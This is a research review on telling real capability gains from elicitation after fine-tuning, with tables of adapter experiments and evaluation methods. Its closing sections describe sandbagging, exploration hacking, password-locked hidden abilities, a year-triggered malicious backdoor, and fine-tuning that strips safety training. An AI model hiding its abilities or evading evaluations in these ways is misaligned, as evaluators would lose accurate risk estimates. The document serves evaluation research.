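The base model solved none of the 128 observer problems and about 19% of the 200 StepGame problems. It reached the 32,768-token limit on almost every observer problem and about two-thirds of the StepGame problems because its reasoning looped. A published patch that edits two of the model's matrices mostly stopped the looping, but accuracy rose only to 22% on the observer problems and 34% on StepGame.

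The researchers then trained adapters on 7,168 worked solutions written by a program. The best-known result, 100% and 98.8%, came from training a rank-1 adapter on the patched model. A rank-16 adapter trained on the unpatched base model reached 94% and 97%. The table gives the average number of correct answers over three runs of the test, except in the first row.

| Model | Observer problems (of 128) | StepGame (of 200) |
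|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 32 | 38 |
| Base model | 0 | 38.3 |
| Base model, reasoning in the visible answer | 38.0 | 51.0 |
| The same, with the method described | 31.3 | 42.3 |
| The same, with the method and two worked examples | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Patched model | 28.3 | 67.3 |
| Patched model, rank-16 LoRA trained only on answers | 30.3 | 24.3 |
| Base model, rank-16 LoRA trained on worked solutions | 120.0 | 194.0 |
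| Patched model, rank-1 LoRA trained on worked solutions | 128.0 | 197.7 |

If the base model failed only because it ran out of tokens, getting it to finish should have revealed the ability. Yang and colleagues tested this by switching off its separate thinking phase and asking it to reason in the visible answer, and it then finished nearly all the problems. On two other tasks, which involved comparing distances, its score rose from 13 and 17 correct answers out of 128 to 123 and 115, so it already had that ability. But on the observer problems it still did little better than always giving the most common answer, even with a description of the method and worked examples.

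Two controls suggest that the worked solutions taught the model something. When trained on the same problems with only their answers, the model scored about as well on observer problems as it would have by always giving the most common answer, and worse than that on StepGame. If it had already had a reliable procedure, thousands of correct answers might have been enough to get it to use that procedure. Yang and colleagues also trained an adapter on solutions in which they had replaced each conclusion with a fixed wrong answer, such as "right" for "ahead". The resulting model gave the wrong answer it had been taught on all the observer problems and on 197 of the 200 StepGame problems. The gain therefore came from the content of the solutions and not just from learning to finish in a short format.

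By the definitions used here, this is a capability gain on problems like those in the training data, because the model learned a working procedure that it couldn't carry out when prompted. It could probably already do some of the steps, such as subtracting coordinates, and a better prompt might have done more. But a small dataset or a small adapter doesn't prove elicitation, since 448 worked examples were enough to raise the patched model's scores to 96% and 91%, and the rank-1 adapter had only 676,416 parameters, 0.09% of the model.

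The adapters learned narrow skills. Yang and colleagues trained more adapters on data that left out some kinds of problem. An adapter tested on StepGame problems with unfamiliar sentence patterns reached 82% accuracy, compared with 95% for one that had seen those patterns. An adapter trained only on levels 1 to 5 reached 42% on levels 6 to 10, compared with 93% for one trained on all ten levels and 22% for the patched model.

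The training data for the observer problems left out four of the 16 combinations of heading and answer. On these, two adapters scored 50% and 33%, neither significantly better than the patched model's 24%. For an observer facing east, an adapter could correctly write that right is south, then conclude that a landmark to the south was behind, which is the answer for an observer facing north. It had learned to associate directions with answers instead of following the rule it wrote out.

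The training also disrupted the distance comparisons. The patched model got 94% and 92% of them right, but with the adapters the model scored between 0% and 2%. It gave StepGame answers such as "upper-right", even when the question was about the prices and weights of products. The model may still have been able to compare distances, but the new habit hid it. The same adapter had therefore taught the model a procedure for some problems and changed which procedure it used on others.

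## Tests for a genuine gain in ability

If an adapter raises a model's score by more than sampling error and seed noise can explain, the model may have become better at the task, or it may have learned the answer format, chosen a better procedure more often, or memorised the test problems. Each test below rules out some, but not all, of these explanations. The tests that require the least effort come first because they often make the others unnecessary.

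### A fair baseline

This test requires no training. The experimenter helps the base model in every way that doesn't change its weights, then measures the fine-tuned model's gain over it again. The experimenter tries several prompts on a separate set of problems and keeps the best, puts a few worked examples before each question, and tunes the temperature separately for each model. Both models get the same token limit, and the grader accepts a correct answer in any reasonable form.

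It also helps to know what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. That score would be 67% on the logic problems in the Greek study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore measured accuracy separately for each of the three possible answers and averaged the results, which lowers the score to 33%.

Worked examples matter most when the base model has had no instruction tuning. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) points out that such a model has learned to continue text plausibly rather than to answer correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a wrong option and then explains why that option is wrong, as a textbook might, so a script that checks only the first letter counts the response as a reasoning error.

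In 2025, several researchers found that weak baselines had inflated the gains claimed for reinforcement learning. In a May essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the reported scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below a properly tested base model.

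One of the seven was the study of random rewards, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training with random rewards and 70.8% after. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same starting model on the same problems. Against that baseline, the gain would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5. However, the 64.3% and 70.8% scores come from different set-ups, and better test conditions might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues did not retest it.

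Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided this problem by testing base and trained models under the same conditions. All were complete released models, not LoRA adapters. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning still showed a substantial gain, scoring between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, though Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%. Results were worse for models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested the models. DeepScaleR, built on the same base, did improve, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 compared with the base model's 28.7%.

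The choice of grader can account for most of a measured gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested four pairs of released models with about seven billion weights, each pair a base model and a version trained on maths by reinforcement learning. The models answered multiple-choice questions on other subjects. When Lyu graded the answers with scripts from public code, the trained versions scored an average of 22.5 points higher than the base models. With a script that could also find answers stated in ordinary text, the gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points, 82% less.

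The trained models had learned to put their final answer in a box, the first place most of the public scripts checked. Among outputs with a readable answer, 58.3% of those from the trained models contained a box, compared with 26.6% of those from the base models. When other language models read a sample of the responses instead, they attributed 77% of the gain to format.

The share of a gain that comes from format varies, so there is no standard discount to apply. On a pair of models with 32 billion weights, format explained only about 2% of the gain, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. Even a tolerant grading script can miss answers. On one set of outputs, the measured gain was 30.6 points with the strictest scripts, 9.8 with Lyu's script, and only 1.0 with a script that accepted more ways of stating an option. These differences are a good reason to store every output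 and grade it with at least two scripts, which takes almost no extra effort.

A gain that disappears against a fair baseline is no evidence that the adapter added a new ability, and one that remains may still be a selection gain. The comparison can also be biased against the adapter. A prompt that explains how to solve the problems may give the base model the same knowledge the adapter learned, and choosing the best of many prompts on the test problems themselves will inflate the base model's score.

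### Making both models use the same procedure

The forced-procedure test separates which procedure a model chooses from how well it carries that procedure out. The experimenter first lists the procedures and decides how to recognise each one. The base and fine-tuned models then attempt every problem with every procedure, following either an instruction ("work backwards from the result") or a prefilled opening that commits them to the method. The experimenter then checks which procedure each solution used and compares success rates.

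If each procedure works equally well in both models, the gain came from choosing procedures better. If the same procedure succeeds more often after training, the gain came from executing it better. If a procedure works in the adapted model but the base model produces nothing usable when made to try it, the adapter may have added that procedure. Prefilling the Python sentence, which recovered 15 points without training, was a partial version of this test because it covered only one procedure and only the base model.

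The most common problem is that models don't follow the instruction. The fine-tuned Greek models thought in English less than half the time when told to, and reinforcement learning raised that rate by only 9.1 points. Discarding the solutions that used the wrong procedure brings back the bias the test was meant to remove, because a model may follow the instruction mainly on easy problems. Reporting a range is safer. If a model follows the instruction on 80% of the problems and gets 75% of those right, its success rate had it always followed the instruction would be between 60%, if it failed all the remaining problems, and 80%, if it solved them all.

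Forcing an opening can also make a model worse at a task it can do. An unfamiliar opening may confuse the base model, while the adapted model has seen hundreds like it in training. The wording would then account for part of the difference in their success rates. Trying several openings for each model and adding worked examples reduces this risk. A conclusion that a model lacks a procedure is especially uncertain, because one more prompt might reveal it.

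Fixing the procedure also prevents a test from measuring skill in choosing between procedures. To measure that skill, evaluators can have the adapted model write the first sentence of each solution and the base model finish it. If the base model then does as well as the adapted model does alone, most of the gain came from how the adapted model starts its solutions. The first sentence must be short, since a long one may already contain part of the solution.

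### Counting rare successes with pass@k

A base model may be able to solve a problem but do so rarely. To detect such successes, the experimenter samples n attempts at each problem, counts the c correct ones, and estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the share of selections that contain no correct answer.

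Suppose that 2 of 100 attempts at a problem are correct, so pass@1 is 2%. If 50 of those attempts are drawn at random, the chance that all of them are wrong is (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or 24.7%. The chance that at least one is correct, which is pass@50, is therefore about 75%.

The estimate for a single problem is very uncertain, so only the mean over many problems is worth reporting. With one correct attempt instead of two, the estimated pass@50 would be 50%, and with none it would be zero. The formula above is right on average, but the simpler method of substituting the observed 2% success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 64% here and is too low on average.

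If the trained model is far ahead at k = 1 and the base model catches up at large k, training has made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems. If the trained model is still ahead at large k, it may have learned to solve problems that the base model can't.

But pass@k can miss a genuine improvement. Suppose training raises the success rate of a single procedure from 10% to 90%. This is a large execution gain, and so a capability gain as defined here. Yet pass@50 barely changes, because the base model already had a 99.5% chance of finding the answer at least once in 50 attempts. If the base model matches the trained model at large k, the answers were within its reach, but training may still have done more than change the choice of method.

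### Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do

This measure is at the centre of a dispute about reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on maths, code and visual problems. Its main maths comparisons used complete released models from the Qwen and Llama families, not LoRA adapters. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at k = 128.

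The researchers concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, and even narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did learn to solve problems that their base models could not.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found results that partly fit this pattern, though they sampled far fewer attempts. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's advantage over its base fell from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10. For s1.1-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, its advantage grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. But they found no consistent loss of variety after reinforcement learning, and on AIME 2025 DeepScaleR still led its base by 2.2 points at k = 10.

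The main objection to pass@k is that lucky guesses inflate the score when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the test answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved every problem, but random guessing would have been enough to do the same.

One proposed test counts the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After reinforcement learning with a standard algorithm, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. This measure removes most lucky guesses, but it can't show whether a model has become better at carrying out a procedure or just uses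 its better procedure more often, because either change would make it succeed more reliably.

Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the solutions themselves. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning behind it. The same was true of five out of six of the harder AIME 2024 problems. Code is very hard to get right by guessing, because it has to pass a set of tests.

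Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different result by checking the reasoning on a much larger scale. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a complete model trained from it by reinforcement learning. A solution counted as sound only if another language model judged both the answer and the reasoning correct. The base model still caught up on final answers, but the trained model stayed ahead on sound solutions to AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

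The two findings are compatible, because a base model can produce one sound solution to most problems and still produce far fewer sound solutions overall than the trained model. The judging may also have favoured the trained model somewhat. Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skipped obvious steps would fail even if its method worked. However, they checked some of the judge's decisions by hand.

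Later work shows that the limit can change. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a model with 32 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning on several subjects, stayed ahead of its base on AIME at every k tested. In the same paper, a higher temperature made the attempts more varied, which raised pass@k at large k. Part of a base model's advantage at large k may therefore come from variety that training has reduced but different settings could restore.

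*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of what the model can solve, adds teacher guidance for them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Because the teacher supplies new information, the gains are consistent with the claim that rewards alone add little.

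*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) is a more direct challenge. It found that applying reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints expanded the range of problems they could solve. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the same training only made existing solutions more frequent, possibly because fine-tuning had already supplied the solutions that reinforcement learning would otherwise have discovered.

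For models that use tools, test results also depend on how many steps the model may take, so a limit measured with one number of steps is a poor guide to the limit with another. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 9% of one set of questions within 64 attempts when it had to answer immediately. With up to five rounds of interaction, it solved 81%.

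Yue and colleagues' result therefore describes many of the maths models available in early 2025, and there is good evidence that other training recipes can do more. When testing a new adapter, it helps to set n and k in advance, use problems whose answers are hard to guess, tune the temperature for both models, and read the working on any problem that only one of them solves.

### Placebo training

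A placebo adapter goes through the same training as the real one, with the same number of steps, learning rate and number of seeds, except that the part meant to teach the task contains no useful information. In reinforcement learning, the experimenter replaces the rewards with random ones. In supervised training on short answers, shuffling the answers among the questions breaks the link between question and answer but preserves the format and frequency of the answers. For training on worked solutions, the placebo can use solutions with the same layout to problems the base model already solves.

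If the placebo does as well as the real adapter, the content of the training data wasn't responsible for the gain. The best-known case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved when trained with random rewards. If the real adapter does clearly better, as it did at formatting in the Greek study, the content mattered, but it may only have taught the model which procedure to use, since correct rewards also carry information about that.

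A simple model explains why random rewards ought to do nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe the quality of a grader by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of right answers it rejects)

If the grader's errors are random, the model should learn at a speed proportional to J. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that tosses a coin accepts half the wrong answers and rejects half the right ones, so J = 0 and the rewards should push the model in no particular direction. If J is negative, training should make the model worse.

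In practice, a placebo can still change a model. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested two algorithms on a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. A basic reinforcement-learning algorithm behaved as expected, but GRPO, a popular method that compares attempts within a group, favoured whichever action had been more likely at the start. A placebo will raise the score if the procedure a model is most likely to use is also its best one, and may lower the score if that procedure is poor.

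A placebo adapter that damages the model can make the real adapter look better than it is. Suppose the base model scores 60%, the real adapter 64% and the placebo 52%. The 12-point difference between the two adapters includes 8 points of damage from the placebo, so the experimenter should also compare both adapters with the base model. The risk depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated having 40% of its rewards reversed, but Gupta and Joshi report that training collapsed for Llama-3.1-8B at 30%.

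Deliberately wrong labels make a poor placebo because they teach the model something false, and some may be right by accident. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers built wrong labels from a model's incorrect answers, but 16.4% of those answers were correct. They had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the grader had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

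### Training on some facts and testing on others

If a model answers a factual question correctly only after fine-tuning, it may have learned the fact from the fine-tuning data, or the fact may already have been stored in its weights. To find out which, the experimenter collects facts that can't be worked out from one another, fine-tunes the model on some of them, and tests it only on the rest. The fine-tuning data doesn't contain the test answers, so any large improvement must come from facts that were already stored in the model.

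Deeb and Roger (2024) originally developed the method in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test whether techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge really remove it. Working mainly with Llama 3 8B, they applied three of these techniques to facts such as the years of historical events. They divided the facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four of the groups (probably adjusting all its weights), and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy on the fifth group returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had only become harder to reach.

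This conclusion depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger included a control. They trained a model on four of the five groups of invented names and birth years, none of which it had seen before. Its best score on the remaining group was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so learning some of the birth years hardly helped with the others.

In a harder version of the test, researchers taught a model a set of birthdays, then trained it to hide some while still giving others. This reduced accuracy on the hidden ones to 35%. After retraining on part of the hidden set, the model got 83% of the rest right.

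The same design could show whether the base model already held some of the Wikipedia facts that the rank-1 adapters seemed to learn. An experimenter could take 500 facts that the base model seemed to lack, train an adapter on 400 of them, and test it on the other 100. If accuracy on those 100 rose well above accuracy on a control set of invented facts, the base model already held many of the 100.

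A negative result is weaker evidence, because if a model stores or hides each fact separately, training on some won't recover the others. Deeb and Roger found much lower recovery, below 35%, when they applied two of the techniques to facts the model had learned through fine-tuning. They tried only one such dataset, so they couldn't tell whether this would hold for other fine-tuned facts.

The method doesn't work for skills, because a model that learns a skill from some multiplication problems should also get better at others. The amount of information the model takes from training, as measured by EDL, is a better guide for skills.

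### New, harder and recombined problems

An adapter may also score well because it was trained on the test problems or others very like them. Experimenters can reduce this risk by testing the base and fine-tuned models on problems written after both models' training data was collected, with new numbers and wording, more steps, or familiar steps in new combinations. They can also change a rule in a problem so that a memorised answer becomes wrong.

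Standard benchmarks can fail to detect this kind of narrow learning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training problems gave nearly the same score as training directly on its test problems. But the models did poorly when the type of problem or its difficulty changed, or when a problem contradicted familiar facts. The training and test problems were apparently so similar that models could score well on both without learning a general skill.

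A gain on one edition of a competition can disappear on the next. In retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning, raised the score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%. On AIME 2025 it scored 7.8%, compared with 8.7% for its base model. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both editions. Open-Reasoner-Zero gained more, rising from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from zero to 15.7% on AIME 2025. Memorised problems are one explanation for LIMR's result. Another is that the 2025 problems were harder for this model, so fewer of them were close enough to its ability for a small improvement to show.

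Harder problems can also reveal a gain that doesn't show up on an easy test. In the finite-field experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, only the longer problems showed how much better the backward model had become at inversion, because it already solved nearly all the short ones.

Success on new problems rules out memorised answers, but not a selection gain, because a better habit of choosing methods can carry over too. The forced-procedure test is therefore worth repeating on the new problems. Failure is also ambiguous. Longer problems need more tokens, so a model may reach its token limit on a problem it could otherwise solve. A gain can also be real but limited to familiar problems. For example, the adapters that learned to solve spatial problems from worked solutions had acquired a procedure that worked, but not on unfamiliar combinations.

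### The tests applied to one adapter

In a hypothetical experiment, an experimenter trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter for a model with seven billion weights on worked solutions to problems with old units of measurement, such as finding how many bushels a merchant started with. The model can work forwards or backwards, and it has to remember the conversion factors. Its score rises from 52% to 81%. Adapter scores are averages over five training runs, and the experimenter decided in advance to treat differences of less than 3 points as no change.

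| Test | Base model | After training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 52% | 81% | A gain of 29 points to explain |
| Fair baseline | 63% | 82% | 19 points remain |
| Made to work forwards | 60% | 61% | No change |
| Made to work backwards | 75% | 91% | Execution gain |
| pass@50, working backwards | 97% | 98% | Few or no new problems within reach |
| Placebo adapter, working backwards | 75% | 76% | The content of the solutions mattered |
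| Recall of held-out conversion factors | 65% | 88% | The model already knew most of them |
| Working backwards, factors supplied | 84% | 93% | Better execution apart from recall |
| New and longer problems, factors supplied | 58% | 70% | The improvement carries over |

To make the baseline fair, the experimenter adds four worked examples, doubles the token limit for both models, and accepts answers written in words. The base model's score rises by 11 points and the adapted model's by only 1, so 10 points of the original gain from fine-tuning came from the test conditions.

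In ordinary use, the base model works backwards on 20% of the problems and the adapted model on 70%. Weighting the forced success rates by how often each model uses each method reproduces both scores: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 75% = 63%, and 0.3 × 61% + 0.7 × 91% = 82%. The formula for splitting a change in accuracy attributes 11.25 of the remaining 19 points to selection and 7.75 to execution. Telling the base model to work backwards every time would have raised its score from 63% to 75% without any training.

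The pass@50 result is compatible with a gain in execution. The answers are long numbers that a model is unlikely to guess, so the base model's correct answers within 50 attempts indicate that it could already solve almost every problem. The adapter made it more reliable on a single attempt.

The placebo adapter is trained on solutions with the same layout, but the problems are simple ones in metres and kilograms that the base model already solves. It doesn't change the success rate of working backwards, so practice with the layout can't explain the rise to 91%.

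To test recall of held-out facts, the experimenter splits 200 unrelated conversion factors into five groups and trains new adapters on four groups at a time. Recall of the group left out rises from 65% to 88%, while recall of invented units stays near zero. The original adapter recalls 89%, only one percentage point more, so its training seems to have made stored factors easier to recall and added very few new ones.

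When each problem states the factors, the models don't need to recall them, and the adapted model's advantage in working backwards falls from 16 points to 9. If the same proportion holds in ordinary use, a little over 4 of the 7.75 points for execution come from better calculation and the rest from better recall. The last test uses problems written after training, with six to eight steps instead of two to five. Both models work backwards, and the adapted one still leads by 12 points.

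The adapter has produced a real capability gain, worth roughly 4 of the 29 points gained on the original test. The other 25 came from better test conditions, a better choice of method and easier access to known facts.

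## What fine-tuned behaviour shows about a model's abilities

The experimenter in the hypothetical example needed nine measurements to find out what one adapter had done. People often judge a model's abilities on much less, such as one score before fine-tuning and one after. They conclude that training gave the model an ability, that the model already had it, or that the model lacks it. Each conclusion depends on an assumption that the two scores can't support.

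### Why safety evaluators need the distinction

Before a company releases a model, evaluators test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. A low score is reassuring only if the model will still do badly when other people use it. The summary of *Bits That Count* notes that a model that can do something dangerous, but hasn't yet been given the right prompt, poses a very different risk from one that lacks the ability.

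If a few examples can unlock an ability, almost anyone who can fine-tune the model can use it, and someone may find a prompt that works without any training. But if the model lacks the ability, an attacker first needs data that demonstrate it, such as expert solutions to many similar problems, and people who already have such data may not need the model much.

Teaching a model a new procedure isn't always hard, though. In the spatial experiments, 448 solutions written by a program were enough to teach a small model a procedure it couldn't carry out before. The hard part is getting the examples, because training an adapter on them takes little compute.

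The risk also depends on who can change the weights. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. One of these, by Lermen and colleagues (2023), used LoRA on a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't prevent this kind of fine-tuning. A company that keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model has to worry mainly about what users can get the model to do with prompts.

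### "The fine-tuned model does X, so training gave it the ability"

Fine-tuning gives a model a new ability only if the base model lacked it, but usually the experimenter has seen only that the base model didn't show it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. If such a prompt exists but the evaluator doesn't know it, they call the capability hidden from that evaluator.

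The researchers hid abilities in this way by fine-tuning each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Without the password, for example, their programming model, which had seven billion weights, imitated the poor answers of a model with one billion. They then fine-tuned the models further without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Someone who didn't know about the password might think the model had learned to program from one example, when it had only stopped imitating a bad programmer.

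When judging whether a model has an ability, Greenblatt and colleagues exclude prompts that supply it. To find out whether a model can translate French words into English, an evaluator may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not put a French–English dictionary in the prompt. Without this exclusion, a defender of the conclusion could object that this criticism goes too far, because a model can do almost anything with a long enough prompt, and so training would never count as giving it an ability.

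Many prompts fall between these two. Ten translated words are a small piece of a dictionary, but they also show the model what kind of answer to give. The evaluator can separate the two effects by testing only other words. If the model translates those better, the improved translations can't have come from the examples. Procedures are harder to test this way because a description of a method applies to every problem. Still, a model sometimes fails even with a prompt that explains everything, as the base model did in the spatial experiments.

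Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because no one can try every prompt. A claim that training added an ability is therefore only as strong as the attempts to find that ability beforehand, and the experimenter should list those attempts. For the Greek models, the researchers tried only plain instructions.

### "A small adapter unlocked X, so the base model had the ability"

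People who reason this way assume that a small amount of training can't supply X. Whether that is true depends on how much information X requires. Rank-1 adapters have stored thousands of facts, and simple behaviours need far less information than that. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model already acts maliciously whenever its prompt mentions the year 2024. If the evaluator trains the model on examples of exactly that behaviour and the model then shows it, the evaluator can't tell from the result whether the model did so before training. Even GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, could probably learn such a rule.

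In other cases, though, the training is too small to have supplied the ability. One example program can't contain the solutions to hundreds of other programming problems, and a Qwen model whose maths scores improved after training only 13 numbers can't have learned mathematics from that training. A careful conclusion is that the base model already had whatever the training could not have supplied. That is nearly all of the ability in a programming model trained on one example, but it may be only the ability to read the questions and write the answers when an adapter was trained on 3,000 facts.

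More convincing evidence comes from tests on which the training examples are little help. The held-out-facts test does this for knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues did something similar for skills by training locked models on 512 good examples from one area and testing them on others. Training on one part of mathematics unlocked the rest completely. Training on one group of MMLU subjects also helped with others, though by varying amounts. The researchers also locked one model on both mathematics and programming, and training on one could unlock the other. Since 512 maths solutions teach very little programming, most of the recovered programming ability must already have been in the model.

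Retraining locked models on answers from the weak model they had learned to imitate slightly raised the share of correct answers on two of the four tasks. This is surprising because those answers were no better than what the locked models already produced, so the improvement can't have come from better examples.

These models may have been unusually easy to unlock across areas because the researchers had trained a single habit into them, imitating a weaker model, and removing it in one area could remove it in all of them. Training on a kind of problem that the locking hadn't included was much less effective. So when an ability reappears in an area the training didn't cover, that is good evidence that the model already had it, but the model may still have an ability that doesn't reappear.

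### "Fine-tuning did not raise the score, so the model lacks the ability"

This conclusion is sound only if the training would have worked on a model that had the ability. Researchers can check this by hiding an ability in a model on purpose and trying to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues got the following results when they trained such "locked" models on good examples.

| Task | Locked model | Recovery of the hidden ability |
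|---|---|---|
| Programming | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Nearly complete, from a few examples |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Nearly complete, from a few examples |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Fast at first, but a large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Nearly complete, from a few hundred examples |

The gap on explaining errors did not come from a missing ability. The locked model recovered almost completely when fine-tuned on explanations from the strong model it imitates when given the password. The other explanations were good, but the locked model apparently couldn't imitate them well.

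Mediocre examples were a more serious problem. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden ability, no matter how many answers they were trained on. An evaluator could therefore underestimate a model that is better at a task than anyone who can write examples for it. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude model.

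When good examples aren't available, evaluators can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the ability to program and to explain errors. It worked less well in maths, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at maths and so produced few correct solutions to reward. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, although the model still had the full ability.

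In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) later compared fine-tuning with other methods, using password-locked models and a second kind that is harder to unlock. They made the second kind with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's hidden states on chosen inputs.

On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken models. Training those models only to stop refusing requests also worked, which is useful when no one can write good examples. Combining methods generally helped, such as giving solved examples and writing the start of the model's answer. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

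An evaluator who used only prompts would therefore have found the hidden knowledge but missed the hidden programming skill, and one who used only steering would have missed both. The two studies concern fine-tuning in general rather than LoRA, so an evaluator who relies on a LoRA adapter should also check that it can recover a hidden ability.

Evaluators can never rule out every hidden ability and have to decide anyway, so they could reasonably use a less strict standard if they treat a failed attempt to unlock an ability as evidence whose strength depends on the method. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If the training would unlock the ability 90% of the time in a model that has it, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the training would work only 40% of the time, the probability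 falls only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. Trying a second method helps only if it wouldn't fail for the same reason as the first.

### When a failed attempt sets a limit

Safety evaluators often want an upper limit on how well a model will perform once people are using it. They usually can't test the dangerous task itself, so they choose a safer stand-in, such as hiding faults in practice code, and fine-tune the model to do it as well as possible. They then use the result to estimate how much harm the model could do.

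The main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. To rule it out, evaluators have to argue that the model would also sandbag during fine-tuning, that training would penalise this, and that the penalty would stop it, but any of these claims could be wrong.

Suppose that evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and pick five at random for training. If the model holds back on only one of them, such as colluding with copies of itself, there is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test set. The training tasks then include none on which the model holds back, so training doesn't push it to stop. The evaluators could train on tasks more like the test, but then they might teach the model the ability they wanted to measure. Training on similar tasks makes sense if they only need an upper limit, because overestimating the model is then the safer mistake, but not if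 they want to know what the model could already do.

Training penalises a model for holding back only if the examples or the grading are good enough to expose it. In reinforcement learning, a grader who can't distinguish a model's best work from its second-best gives both the same reward. Models may have better ways of working than the people who write the examples. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Fine-tuning such an agent to work like a person might make it perform worse.

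There is a good argument that a suitable penalty would stop a model from holding back, since the change is simple and experiments with password-locked models suggest that a few examples can be enough to bring it about. But a model that holds back on one task in a thousand loses at most 0.1 percentage points of its average score, which gives training little to correct. Reinforcement learning can also reward only what a model tries, so a model could protect a hidden ability by never trying its best strategies, which researchers call exploration hacking. Evaluators can respond by suggesting strategies and checking that the model carries them out properly.

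Evaluators can also look for signs of selective failure. A model that holds back only on dangerous tasks may do worse on them than smaller models of the same family, or fail easy problems while solving harder ones. If it holds back on everything, its developers will notice that it performs poorly and train it to do better. These checks work best for familiar skills. No one has a clear idea of how well a model should be able to deceive a monitoring system, so a deliberately low score on that task might go unnoticed.

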